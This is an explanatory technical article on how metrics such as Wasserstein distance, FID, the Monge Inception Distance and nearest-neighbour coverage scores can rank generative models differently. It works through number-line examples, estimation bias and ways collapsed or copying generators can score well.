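# How the choice of metric changes the ranking of generative models: Wasserstein distance, nearest-neighbour distances and coverage scores

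## What is compared, and a small example in which every ranking differs

A generative model, called a generator here, learns from a set of real data and produces new samples that should resemble it, such as photographs, 3D shapes, molecules or survey answers. Choosing between two generators requires a measure of how well each one imitates the data. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reviewed more than 24 quantitative measures, mainly for one family of generators, and found no consensus on which was best. The measures respond to different properties of the samples, so a generator that ranks first under one measure can rank last under another.

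### Why researchers compare samples

Likelihood is an older statistical measure. To compute it, one takes real items that the model did not see in training, finds the probability (or density, for continuous data) that the model assigns to each, and averages the logarithms. For digital images, if the logarithms are in base 2, the negative of this average is the average number of bits per image that a lossless compressor built on the model would need.

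Many generators have no computable likelihood. The clearest example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which draws a random vector z from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and passes it through a neural network G to get a sample x = G(z). As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, this defines the distribution of x only implicitly, so one can sample from it but usually cannot evaluate its density at a given point. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) puts energy-based models and many scientific simulators in the same class. It lists Gaussian mixtures, normalizing flows, variational autoencoders, autoregressive models and diffusion models among those that do allow a likelihood.

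Even there the number can be expensive or inexact. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, need hundreds to thousands of network evaluations for a single likelihood, according to Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*. Most of the newer methods that cut sampling to a few steps give up the likelihood altogether. Ai and colleagues offer a remedy that makes both sampling and likelihood about a hundred times cheaper, but *FestDPO* (2026) still describes many few-step generators as having no tractable likelihood. Other models supply only a lower bound. For a model with hidden variables z and an approximate posterior q,

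log p(x) = L(q) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ),

where L(q) is the bound that papers report and the second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the gap between the bound and the truth. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) points out that this gap varies with the model's hidden structure and is generally intractable, so a difference between two bounds may be a difference in slack.

Suppose all of that were solved and every generator came with a cheap, exact likelihood. It still would not tell us how good the samples are. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, gave the early warning on this point, and their argument is short enough to repeat in full. Take an excellent model p and a terrible one q, say white noise. Build a generator that uses p for 1% of its samples and q for the other 99%. Nearly everything it produces is noise. Its log-likelihood, however,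 satisfies

log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100,

and log 100 is about 4.61 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats per image. Spread over the 3,072 colour values in such an image, the penalty for 99% noise is about 0.002 bits per value, which vanishes when a paper rounds to two decimals.

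The opposite failure is just as easy to build. A lookup table that replays training images with imperceptible noise produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on unseen data. Replacing the white noise in the first construction with this lookup table turns a good density model into a generator that copies its training images 99% of the time, and again lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats.

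Likelihood and image quality can also conflict in ordinary trained models, not only in such artificial mixtures. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, evaluated two diffusion models on CIFAR-10. VDM, which was designed for likelihood, reached 2.64 bits per dimension, against 3.21 for EDM, which was designed for image quality. Lower is better. On FID, which is computed from samples and is also better when lower, VDM got 9.37 and EDM 2.02. The likely reason is that likelihood depends heavily on fine pixel statistics, while the look of an image depends mostly on its overall structure. The two measures do not always disagree. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers, though it used small image patches and models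 that all had the same training objective.

This conflict between likelihood and FID can be avoided. Esfandiari and colleagues used EDM for the very noisy early steps and VDM for the last, almost imperceptible ones. The merged model scored 2.63 bits, slightly better than VDM, and an FID of 2.01, slightly better than EDM. *Generative Frontiers* adds that for larger language models, likelihood is a useful proxy for what a model can do after further training. Likelihood is therefore informative, but it cannot replace looking at the samples.

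Researchers once tried to approximate a model's likelihood from its samples with the Parzen window estimate. This method places a small Gaussian on every generated sample, treats the average of these Gaussians as the model's density, and computes the likelihood of real test data under it. Theis and colleagues showed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that the resulting rankings can be badly misleading. Images from the training set, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243 nats, and a GAN scored 225. A crude generator that picks at random from 10,000 cluster averages of the training digits scored highest, at 313, although its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity. Another model scored 282, so the training images ranked third.

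### Two sets of points and the scores that compare them

Sample-based scores compare a set of generated samples with a reference set of real data. Most also require a distance between items, and pixel-by-pixel distances work poorly for images. Theis and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by a few pixels and looked up the nearest training image after each shift. The changes were barely visible, but in their examples a shift of two pixels was enough to change the nearest neighbour.

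Evaluators therefore use a trained network, called an encoder, to turn each item into a vector, and measure distances between the vectors. The traditional encoder for images is Inception-v3, an image classifier. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found that commonly reported scores such as FID do not reflect how realistic people find the output of diffusion models, and they recommend DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. The encoder is part of the metric, because changing it changes the distances between the same images.

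Real data usually come in clusters called modes, such as one class of image. Most of what people want from a generator is fidelity and diversity. Fidelity is how close the generated samples are to real data, and diversity is how much of the range of the real data they reach. A generator can fail on either one alone. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) object to single-number scores because they give the size of a discrepancy without showing which of the two is at fault. Neither term quite covers proportion, since a generator may reach every mode with flawless samples and still produce the modes in the wrong amounts.

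The scores that matter for the rest of the subject fall into a few families:

- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The usual picture is of moving one pile of dirt until it has the shape of another.
- FID and FD-DINOv2 are both the Fréchet distance, which is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians fitted to the encoded images. FID uses Inception-v3 features and FD-DINOv2 uses DINOv2 features.
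- Kernel discrepancy, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out under the name maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average similarity of items within each set with the average similarity between the sets.
- Fidelity distance is the average distance from a generated sample to its nearest real item, and coverage distance is the average distance from a real item to its nearest generated sample. Vashist and colleagues call them Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage.
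- Nearest-neighbour test accuracy is how often an item's nearest neighbour in the pooled sets comes from the same set as the item does. At 50% the sets are indistinguishable by this test.
- Precision, Recall, Density and Coverage all rest on neighbourhood balls, where the ball around a data point reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Precision is the share of generated samples inside the real balls, and Recall is the share of real items inside the generated ones. Density is how many real balls hold an average generated sample, and Coverage is the share of real balls that hold at least one.
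- Mode coverage is the share of known modes that receive at least a set number or share of samples.

### Three generators, three winners

A constructed example on a number line is enough to make these scores disagree. Let 90% of the real data lie at 0 and 10% at 10, so that there is a common mode and a rare one. Three generators try to imitate them:

- Generator A puts everything at 0.
- Generator B puts half of its samples at 0.1 and half at 10.1.
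- Generator C puts 90% at 0.5 and 10% at 10.5.

The table gives the full sums. The Wasserstein distance here is Wasserstein-1, which weights the mass moved by the distance it travels. A mode counts as covered if at least one sample lies within the stated radius of it.

| Metric | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 10.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 4.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | C, A, B |
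| Fidelity distance | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | A, B, C |
| Coverage distance | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | B, C, A |
| Mode coverage, radius 1 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | B and C tie, then A |
| Mode coverage, radius 0.25 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | B, A, C |

B's Wasserstein distance is 4.1, and almost all of it comes from the 40% of its samples that sit at the wrong mode. On a line, sorting both sets of samples and matching them in order minimizes the average distance moved, as Bischoff and colleagues note. The half of B's samples at 0.1 moves to 0. The real data have another 40% of their mass at 0, so 40% of B's samples must move there from 10.1. The last 10% moves from 10.1 to 10.

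Each generator comes first on one of the three distances and last on another. Any two of the distances disagree on the order of two of the three pairs of generators. A majority vote doesn't produce a ranking, because C beats A, A beats B and B beats C, each on two of the three distances. Averaging the ranks doesn't separate the generators either, because each has an average rank of 2.

In the two rows for mode coverage, the ranking changes even though the metric stays the same and only its threshold differs. At radius 1, C covers both modes and beats A. At radius 0.25, none of C's samples count because each is 0.5 away from a mode, so A beats C despite missing half the modes. Neither radius is wrong. The radius sets how large an error still counts as a hit, and a reader who sees only the final fraction can't tell that someone chose it.

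Likelihood does not settle the ranking either. Without smoothing, all three generators have an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, because A gives the rare value zero probability and B and C give both values zero probability. If we smooth them with a Parzen window, using Gaussians of standard deviation 1 and leaving out a constant that all three share, the averages are about −0.45 for C, −0.70 for B and −5.0 for A. None of the distances gave this order. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the averages become −0.77 for B, −2.33 for C and −80 for A, so B ranks first.

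The rankings also depend on how far apart the modes are. A's Wasserstein distance is the missing 10% multiplied by the distance between the modes, so C beats A only when the modes are more than 5 apart. If the rare mode is moved to 4, along with the samples of B and C that belong to it, A's Wasserstein distance falls to 0.4 and A beats C, which stays at 0.5. For images, the distance between modes depends on the encoder, so changing the encoder can reorder the generators even when the metric's formula stays the same.

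Faults like these also arise when a model is fitted to data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. When they minimised kernel discrepancy or the Jensen–Shannon divergence (which is related to GAN training), the Gaussian fitted one mode and ignored other parts of the data, much as A does. When they maximised likelihood, it spread over all the data and put a lot of probability in regions with no data.

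The best generator depends on what the samples are for. A never produces the rare type. A hospital that wants synthetic scans to train a detector for a rare disease would get no cases of the disease from A, even if the healthy scans were perfect. It should therefore look at coverage distance. The missing type may not matter to someone who needs a single plausible image to fill a hole in a photograph.

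B reaches both types and lands close to each, but it produces the rare one five times as often as it should. This doesn't matter to a user who wants examples of every type and can reweight them afterwards, but it is a serious problem for an analyst who estimates averages from the generated records. The true mean is 1.0, while the samples from A, B and C have means of 0, 5.1 and 1.5. The errors are therefore 1.0, 4.1 and 0.5, which equal the Wasserstein distances in the table because, for each generator in this example, all the mass that moves goes in the same direction. Wasserstein distance is therefore the right score for this analyst, and C is the right generator because it has the smallest error.

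C gets the proportions right, but every sample is off by 0.5. If an error of that size makes each molecule unstable, correct proportions don't help a chemist who plans to synthesise the molecules one at a time. That chemist would do better with A or B, which both rank above C on fidelity distance.

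## What Wasserstein distance rewards and what it misses

When samples lie on a number line, it is easy to see which ones have to move and how far. For images or molecules, finding the least total movement that turns one set into the other requires solving an optimisation problem.

### Mass times distance

A transport plan γ between two distributions P and Q fixes how much mass goes from each point x to each point y. It has to use exactly the mass that P holds at every x and deliver exactly the mass that Q holds at every y. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest such plan:

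W_p(P, Q) = ( min over γ of E‖x − y‖^p )^(1/p),

where the pair (x, y) follows γ. For two sets of N samples each, a plan only has to match every generated sample with one real item. The Hungarian method finds the best matching exactly, in time that grows as N³, as Bischoff and colleagues note.

On a line, the sorted matching that gave the distances for the three generators is the best one for every order from 1 upwards. For order 1, the distance also equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which show the share of each distribution's mass at or below x. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) uses this shortcut in a proof. It works because the gap between the curves at any x is the net mass that has to cross x, so adding up the gaps gives the total travel. Generator B put half of its samples at 0.1 and half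 at 10.1. Its gap is 0.9 from 0 to 0.1, 0.4 from 0.1 to 10, and 0.5 from 10 to 10.1. The area is 0.09 + 3.96 + 0.05 = 4.1, the same distance that the sorted matching gave.

There is also a dual form, which is useful for seeing what order 1 guarantees:

W₁(P, Q) = max over f of | E_P f − E_Q f |,

where f ranges over all functions whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If a generator's Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.5, the average of any such quantity over its samples is off by at most 0.5. This is why the distance suited the analyst who wanted averages.

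An error's contribution to the Wasserstein distance is the misplaced mass multiplied by the distance it has to move. Suppose one generator drops a mode that holds 10% of the data and produces a neighbouring mode instead, at a distance of 1. Its Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Another generator misplaces only 1% of its samples, but they land 100 away from where they belong, so its Wasserstein distance is 1.0. Total variation distance, which measures misplaced mass regardless of how far away it is, gives 0.10 and 0.01 and so ranks the two generators the other way round. In practice, a generator can merge two dog breeds with little effect on its Wasserstein score if the encoder puts them close together, while a handful of corrupted images can dominate that score.

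This sensitivity to geometry is also the main attraction of the distance. In *VERaiPHY*, a statistical guide for physicists who use machine learning, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) point out that Wasserstein distance stays meaningful even when two distributions do not overlap. Total variation is at its maximum in that case, no matter how far the generator's distribution is from the real one.

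Wasserstein distance is a single total, so it can't show which error produced it. When the two modes in the earlier example are 5 apart, generators A and C both score 0.5, although A misses the rare type altogether and C only shifts every sample a little.

Order 2 breaks this tie because it squares the distances before averaging them. A's squared Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, and C's is 0.25. If the modes are 4 apart, the two orders give opposite rankings. A is better on order 1, but C is better on order 2, with a squared distance of 0.25 against A's 1.6. A would be better on order 2 only if the rare mode were within about 1.6 of the common one. Order 2 therefore gives more weight to a few long moves and less to many short ones than order 1 does. A paper that reports "the Wasserstein distance" without the order omits a detail that can change the ranking.

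### Why samples overstate the distance

Evaluators have only samples, and two samples from the same distribution almost never coincide, so the measured distance between them is positive even though the true distance is zero. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, a paper on comparing political preferences, explains why averaging doesn't help. Random errors in a difference of means can cancel because some are positive and some negative, but a distance is never negative, so its errors accumulate.

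The bias also exists when the distributions differ. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) proves that the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance between samples is never below the true value, whatever the sample sizes. In its dual form, the squared distance is a maximum over test functions. The function that is best for the full distributions gives the true value on average when applied to samples. Choosing the best function for each particular set of samples can only raise the result.

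Choosing the function on one half of the samples and evaluating it on the other half biases the estimate downward instead of upward. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two Gaussians of standard deviation 1 whose means are 1 apart, which makes the true Wasserstein-1 distance 1. If one real and one generated sample determine the function, the two samples are in the wrong order 24% of the time, and the expected estimate is about 0.52.

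The same paper proves that no unbiased estimator exists. If two different distributions are mixed with weights 1 − α and α, the true distance from this mixture to the even mixture is proportional to |½ − α|, which has a corner at α = ½. The expected value of any estimator based on m samples from the mixture is a polynomial in α of degree at most m, so it has no corner and cannot equal the true distance for every α.

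The bias shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. Hung gives the known rates for the order-1 Wasserstein distance. With n samples, the expected error falls as n^(−1/2) in one dimension, slightly more slowly in two, and as n^(−1/D) when the dimension D is greater than two. At D = 20, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples.

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that the images in CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, vary along roughly 20 dimensions, far fewer than their pixel counts. They drew pairs of samples from a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions and computed the Wasserstein distance between them. The distance should have been zero, since both samples came from the same distribution, but it was still far from zero with 10,000 points in each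 sample. By extrapolating from a line fitted to their results, they estimated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

A bootstrap interval doesn't correct this bias. Hung explains that the bootstrap resamples from data that are already too far apart, so the interval describes variation around an inflated value. Hung instead recommends a permutation baseline, which involves pooling the two sets, shuffling the labels, recomputing the distance, and repeating. This shows how large a distance to expect if both sets came from the same distribution. It doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the true distance, but it keeps readers from mistaking noise for a difference.

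Inflated scores can change the ranking of generators, because the amount of inflation depends on how varied each generator's samples are.

### How a collapsed generator can win

Bellemare and colleagues use a coin as an example. The real data are 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the generator produces 1 with probability θ. The true Wasserstein-1 distance is |0.6 − θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0.6.

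Now suppose the reference set contains a single observation. With probability 0.6 it is a 1, and the distance to the generator is 1 − θ. With probability 0.4 it is a 0, and the distance is θ. The expected score is

0.6 (1 − θ) + 0.4 θ = 0.6 − 0.2θ.

This average distance keeps falling as θ rises to 1. A collapsed generator that only produces 1 scores 0.40, which is better than the perfect generator's 0.48. Averaging over many one-observation comparisons doesn't help, since both scores are already averages.

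More data in each comparison helps. With m observations, the generator with the lowest expected score has θ equal to the median of the observed share of 1s, whereas the correct θ is the mean. With six observations the median is 2/3, and a generator with θ = 2/3 scores 0.160, compared with 0.166 for the perfect generator and 0.40 for the collapsed one. The best-scoring generator is still slightly wrong, but the collapsed one now scores much worse than the perfect one. The gap between median and mean is always smaller than 1/m, and Bellemare and colleagues prove more generally that the slope a training algorithm follows converges to the true slope as the sample grows.

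Rare modes need larger reference samples. Dropping a mode entirely gives the best expected Wasserstein score whenever the reference sample is more likely than not to contain no example of it. This is true for samples of up to 6 observations if the mode makes up 10% of the data, up to 68 if it makes up 1%, and up to 692 if it makes up 0.1%. Training batches are often this small. Reference sets for evaluation are usually much larger, but a mode can still be rare enough for the same problem to occur.

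In high dimensions, collapse can improve a model's Wasserstein distance even when the data has no rare type. Stanczuk and colleagues used pixel distances to compare random batches of CelebA faces with three fixed batches. The expected Wasserstein-1 distance was 47.91 for a batch that repeated the average face and 39.44 for a batch of cluster centres. A batch of real faces had a larger, and therefore worse, distance than both.

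In a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian, a random point lies about 4.4 from the centre, but two random points lie about 6.2 from each other. Matching the points of two samples brings partners somewhat closer than that, though not by much in a small batch, so the points are still closer to the centre than to their partners in another genuine sample. Stanczuk and colleagues found that the centre scored better than a genuine sample once the dimension exceeded about 15. They also proved that among all distributions on k points, the one closest to the data in Wasserstein-1 sits on k cluster centres. Cluster averages of digits had similarly scored better than real digits under the Parzen estimate, though for a different reason.

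With enough samples, real faces will have a lower Wasserstein distance than the average face, because their distance tends to zero and the average face's does not. But their distance shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/D), so the number of samples needed can be impractically large.

The loss of a Wasserstein GAN's critic, the second network, which is meant to estimate the Wasserstein distance, is not a reliable way to rank generators by that distance. In the same paper, the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was 41.21, but the critic's estimate after 300,000 updates was about a tenth of that. In training on faces, a method that tracked the distance between batches accurately produced blurry images, while the usual, inaccurate method produced realistic ones.

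### Slices and entropy

The sliced Wasserstein distance replaces the high-dimensional problem with many one-dimensional ones. It projects both sets of samples onto random directions, sorts the projected values along each direction, computes the one-dimensional distances, and averages them. Each direction takes time of order N log N, compared with N³ for the full problem. Under mild conditions, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the dimension.

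The sliced Wasserstein distance is a lower bound on the full Wasserstein distance, and adding slices doesn't make it converge to the full distance. Bischoff and colleagues warn that if two distributions differ along only a few directions, most random slices are nearly perpendicular to those directions and show little of the difference. Grosso and colleagues add that the sliced distance can easily miss differences in how variables depend on each other, because detecting them depends on which slices are drawn.

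Entropy regularisation keeps the full space and changes the problem. It adds a penalty to the cost of each plan,

ε · KL( γ ‖ P ⊗ Q ),

which is zero when the plan spreads the mass from every x over all of Q in proportion. A larger ε therefore gives a blurrier plan. An iterative method called Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this version quickly. Because the regularised cost W_ε between a distribution and itself is no longer zero, the usual score, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts the self-costs:

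S_ε(P, Q) = W_ε(P, Q) − ½ W_ε(P, P) − ½ W_ε(Q, Q).

The Sinkhorn divergence approaches the ordinary transport cost, which converges slowly, as its regularisation parameter ε goes to zero. As ε grows, it approaches a kernel discrepancy, whose estimation error falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, where n is the number of samples. In a 20-dimensional test by Stanczuk and colleagues with ε = 100, the divergence was close to zero at 500 samples.

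The cost function determines how much sensitivity is lost in exchange for that stability. With plain distances, the large-ε limit still detects any difference between two distributions. With squared distances, the limit is the squared distance between their means, so a generator that only repeats the average item gets a perfect score of zero. Intermediate values of ε give a compromise between the Wasserstein distance and this limit, and two papers that use different values are using different metrics.

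Using a loss with better statistical properties did not produce better images either. Stanczuk and colleagues trained generators directly on the Sinkhorn divergence, with ε from 0.01 to 100, and got blurry, similar-looking faces each time. They attribute this to the pixel-by-pixel distance used to compute the divergence. Comparing images through an encoder may remove the blur, but the sampling bias exists in any high-dimensional space.

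### FID as the Gaussian case

FID avoids the matching problem by assuming a shape. For any plan between P and Q, with means μ and covariance matrices Σ, the squared cost expands to

E‖x − y‖² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q − 2 tr C,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and C is the covariance between x and y under the plan. Only C depends on the plan. In one dimension it can be at most σ_P σ_Q, so the cost is at least (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)². In more dimensions the largest possible value of tr C is tr (Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2). Two Gaussians reach this limit, because a linear map turns one into the other. Their squared Wasserstein-2 distance is therefore

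‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2 (Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2) ).

FID is this formula applied to the means and covariances of Inception-v3 features. When the features are not Gaussian, FID is a lower bound on the squared distance and can be far below it.

A standard normal distribution and a uniform distribution on a cube with sides from −√3 to √3 both have mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, with no correlations, so the formula gives exactly zero. The true squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them is about 0.046 per coordinate, or about 93 in 2,048 dimensions, the size of the Inception feature vector. If the real data followed the normal distribution, practically none of it would lie inside the cube, because about 8% of the distribution lies outside the cube's range in each of the 2,048 coordinates.

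A generator with very few distinct outputs can also get a perfect FID. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, show how to match the mean and covariance of any distribution in 2,048 dimensions with 4,096 weighted points. They place two points along each principal axis of the data, on opposite sides of the mean, and weight each pair by the variance along that axis. A generator whose images had only those 4,096 feature vectors, in those proportions, would have an FID of zero.

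FID also has a sampling bias that depends on the number of images. In an oracle test, Vashist and colleagues compared real ImageNet photographs with the full training set. A sample of 10,000 photographs had an FID of 4.13, and a sample of 50,000 had an FID of 0.85.

FID can rank generators wrongly even when each is evaluated with the same number of samples. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed two artificial generators in 2,048 dimensions with true FIDs of 1123.0 and 1114.8. With 50,000 samples, the standard number, the estimates averaged 1133.7 and 1136.2, and the worse generator had the lower, and so better, estimate in all 100 repetitions. With 100,000 samples they averaged 1128.0 and 1126.4, and the better generator ranked first every time. Because the estimates varied so little between repetitions, repeating the test with 50,000 samples would not have revealed the error.

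Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, point out that, in general, the bias depends on the generator. Most of the bias is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so they compute FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to infinitely many samples. A crude two-point version works on the example above. Doubling each generator's estimate at 100,000 samples and subtracting its estimate at 50,000 gives 1122.3 and 1116.6, which are close to the true values and rank the generators correctly.

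### What the Monge Inception Distance changes

Berthet and colleagues propose to replace the Gaussian formula with slices. Their Monge Inception Distance (MIND) projects the encoded images onto M random directions u and averages the squared one-dimensional distances:

MIND = (3d / M) · Σ W₂²( real features along u, generated features along u ),

where d is the number of features. Between 100 and 1,000 directions were enough in their tests. The factor 3d, about 6,000 for Inception features, has no deeper meaning. They chose it so that the numbers would look like FIDs.

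Most of the evidence concerns how many samples MIND needs. On ImageNet-64, which contains ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, MIND separated a diffusion model's images from real ones with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. The researchers also blurred real images, pasted faint squares on them, or mixed in a few percent of celebrity faces, and checked whether each score ranked the levels of damage correctly. With 5,000 or more samples, MIND did as well as kernel discrepancy, and FID did worse on all three tasks. Computing MIND on 5,000 samples was more than a hundred times faster than computing FID.

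The most relevant test for rankings used five checkpoints of one diffusion model, saved at different points in training. MIND, kernel discrepancy and a sliced form of FID were about equally good at putting them in order. This is useful for monitoring a training run, but the test is fairly easy because the checkpoints share an architecture and the correct order is the order of training. It doesn't show which score to trust when the scores disagree about two different kinds of generator.

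In the last test, the researchers attacked the metrics by imperceptibly altering 4,096 copies of a single image so that their features moved towards the 4,096 points that give a perfect FID. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, kernel discrepancy to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%. MIND fell the least, but it still dropped by more than two thirds for a set of near-identical pictures.

In theory MIND detects any difference between two distributions, since it is zero only if they are equal. In 2,048 dimensions, however, some differences can be too small to detect in practice. A random one-dimensional projection of the uniform cube sums 2,048 small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it looks almost exactly like a projection of the normal distribution. The MIND between the two is roughly 0.0002. Two samples of 5,000 items from the same normal distribution would already differ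 by more than 2, so sampling noise in MIND would hide the difference that FID misses completely.

Slicing also changes the relative weight of errors. Suppose the real features follow a standard normal distribution in 2,048 dimensions, one generator shifts a single coordinate by 1, and another doubles the standard deviation of a single coordinate. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance and the Fréchet distance are both 1 for each generator, but MIND is 3 for the shift and about 0.01 for the doubled standard deviation. Real Inception features are correlated and vary much more along some directions than others, so the gap between the MIND scores may well be smaller for them. Still, switching from FID to MIND can reverse the ranking of a generator with a slightly wrong average and one with a badly wrong spread, even with unlimited samples.

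## What nearest-neighbour distances reward and what they miss

Nearest-neighbour distances measure how far each item is from its closest counterpart in the other set. Any number of items can share the same counterpart, whereas a transport plan has to deliver exactly the mass that the real data hold in each place. Wrong proportions in the generated data therefore barely affect nearest-neighbour distances.

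### The scores

Let x₁, …, x_n be the real items and y₁, …, y_N the generated samples. Then

fidelity distance = (1/N) Σ_j min_i ‖y_j − x_i‖,

coverage distance = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖x_i − y_j‖.

Neither nearest-neighbour distance can exceed the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets, because any transport plan moves an item at least as far as its nearest counterpart. Both can be far smaller, as with generator B on the number line, which had a Wasserstein distance of 4.1 but scored 0.1 on each.

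The sum of the two is the Chamfer distance. Some versions square the distances first, and Vashist and colleagues use the name for the pair of numbers, which they report separately. On the number line, the sum is 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B and 1.0 for C, so B ranks first despite its wrong proportions, and A and C tie.

Best-of-N error is a coverage distance for forecasts. For example, a traffic prediction program uses a car's recent path to predict where it will go next. Several futures are possible, but the recording contains only one, so evaluators draw N predictions, measure the distance from the real future to the closest prediction, and average that distance over many recorded situations.

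Nearest-neighbour test accuracy measures how often an item and its nearest neighbour come from the same set, real or generated, regardless of the distance between them. If the two sets are the same size and a fraction r of the items in a region are real, an item there matches its neighbour with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is ½ only when the two sets are equally dense in that region.

This accuracy does respond to proportions. Suppose the real data have two modes with shares of 90% and 10%, and a generator reproduces the distribution within each mode perfectly but gives each mode a 50% share. With many samples, the accuracy is 59.5%. A generator that produces only the common mode gets 52.6%, which is closer to the ideal 50%. Coverage distance ranks the two generators in the opposite order when the modes are far apart.

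### Copies and near-copies

Fidelity distance is an average over generated samples, and no sample's contribution depends on the others, so a model can minimise it by repeating its single best output. An exact copy of a real item scores zero. If copies are ruled out, the best output lies where the real data are densest, because the nearest real item is closest there.

The lookup table that Theis and colleagues used against likelihood replays training images, so its fidelity distance is zero, a perfect score, if the reference set is the training data. If it replays each image once, its coverage distance is zero too. With held-out data as the reference set, the distances are no longer zero, but copying still scores as well as a perfect generator would, because training images are draws from the real distribution. The ImageNet training images in the oracle test by Vashist and colleagues are the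 same images that a model copying its training set would produce.

Comparing a generator's fidelity distance to the training set with its fidelity distance to a held-out set of the same size exposes copying. The two distances should be about equal if the generator has learned the distribution without copying, whereas a copier is much closer to the training set.

Nearest-neighbour test accuracy appears to catch copying as well. If the generated set is an exact copy of the reference set, every item's nearest neighbour is its twin in the other set, and the accuracy is 0% instead of 50%. But errors below 50% can cancel errors above it. Let a generator copy a fraction c of the reference items, each once, and fill the rest of its output with junk that lies close together and far from any real item. The junk is always classified correctly and the copies never are. An uncopied real item has a copied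 item as its nearest neighbour with probability c, and then the guess is a coin toss. The overall accuracy is

½ (1 − c)(2 − c/2),

which equals 50% at c ≈ 0.44. So a generator whose output is 44% plagiarism and 56% junk passes the test. Reporting the accuracy separately for real and generated items would show the fault, since it is about 44% for the real items and 56% for the generated ones, and a closer look at individual samples would show it at once.

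### Which distribution minimises coverage distance

A model cannot score well on coverage distance by repeating one item, because every real item needs a sample nearby. Even so, the metric does not favour the true distribution.

Take a real item at x and N independent draws from a generator with density q. A ball of radius t around x has volume V tᵈ, where d is the dimension and V the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the ball is small, one draw lands in it with probability about q(x) V tᵈ. The nearest draw is farther than t away exactly when all N draws miss the ball, and the expected value of a distance is the integral of the probability that it exceeds t. Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, uses this identity for any loss. For large N it gives

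expected nearest distance ≈ ∫ exp(−N q(x) V tᵈ) dt = Γ(1 + 1/d) · (N q(x) V)^(−1/d).

The distance therefore scales as (Nq)^(−1/d). Averaging over the real data, with density p, leaves one quantity that depends on the generator:

∫ p(x) q(x)^(−1/d) dx.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one place to another must gain nothing. The gain from adding probability at x is proportional to p(x) q(x)^(−1/d − 1), so this has to be the same everywhere, and

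q ∝ p^(d/(d+1)).

The exponent is below 1, so the best generator's distribution is flatter than the true one. It places fewer samples in dense regions, where an extra sample hardly shortens any distance, and more in sparse ones. The exponent is 1/2 in one dimension, 2/3 in two and 10/11 in ten. With squared distances, the exponent in d dimensions becomes d/(d+2).

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, found the one-dimensional case while studying best-of-N error. They state as a theorem for every dimension that, for large N, the density that minimises the error is approximately proportional to √p, but they prove it only for one dimension. A closing remark extends the proof to any dimension in which the expected nearest distance falls locally as 1/N. In d dimensions that distance falls as N^(−1/d), so for ordinary distances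 the condition holds, and the square root is correct, only when d = 1.

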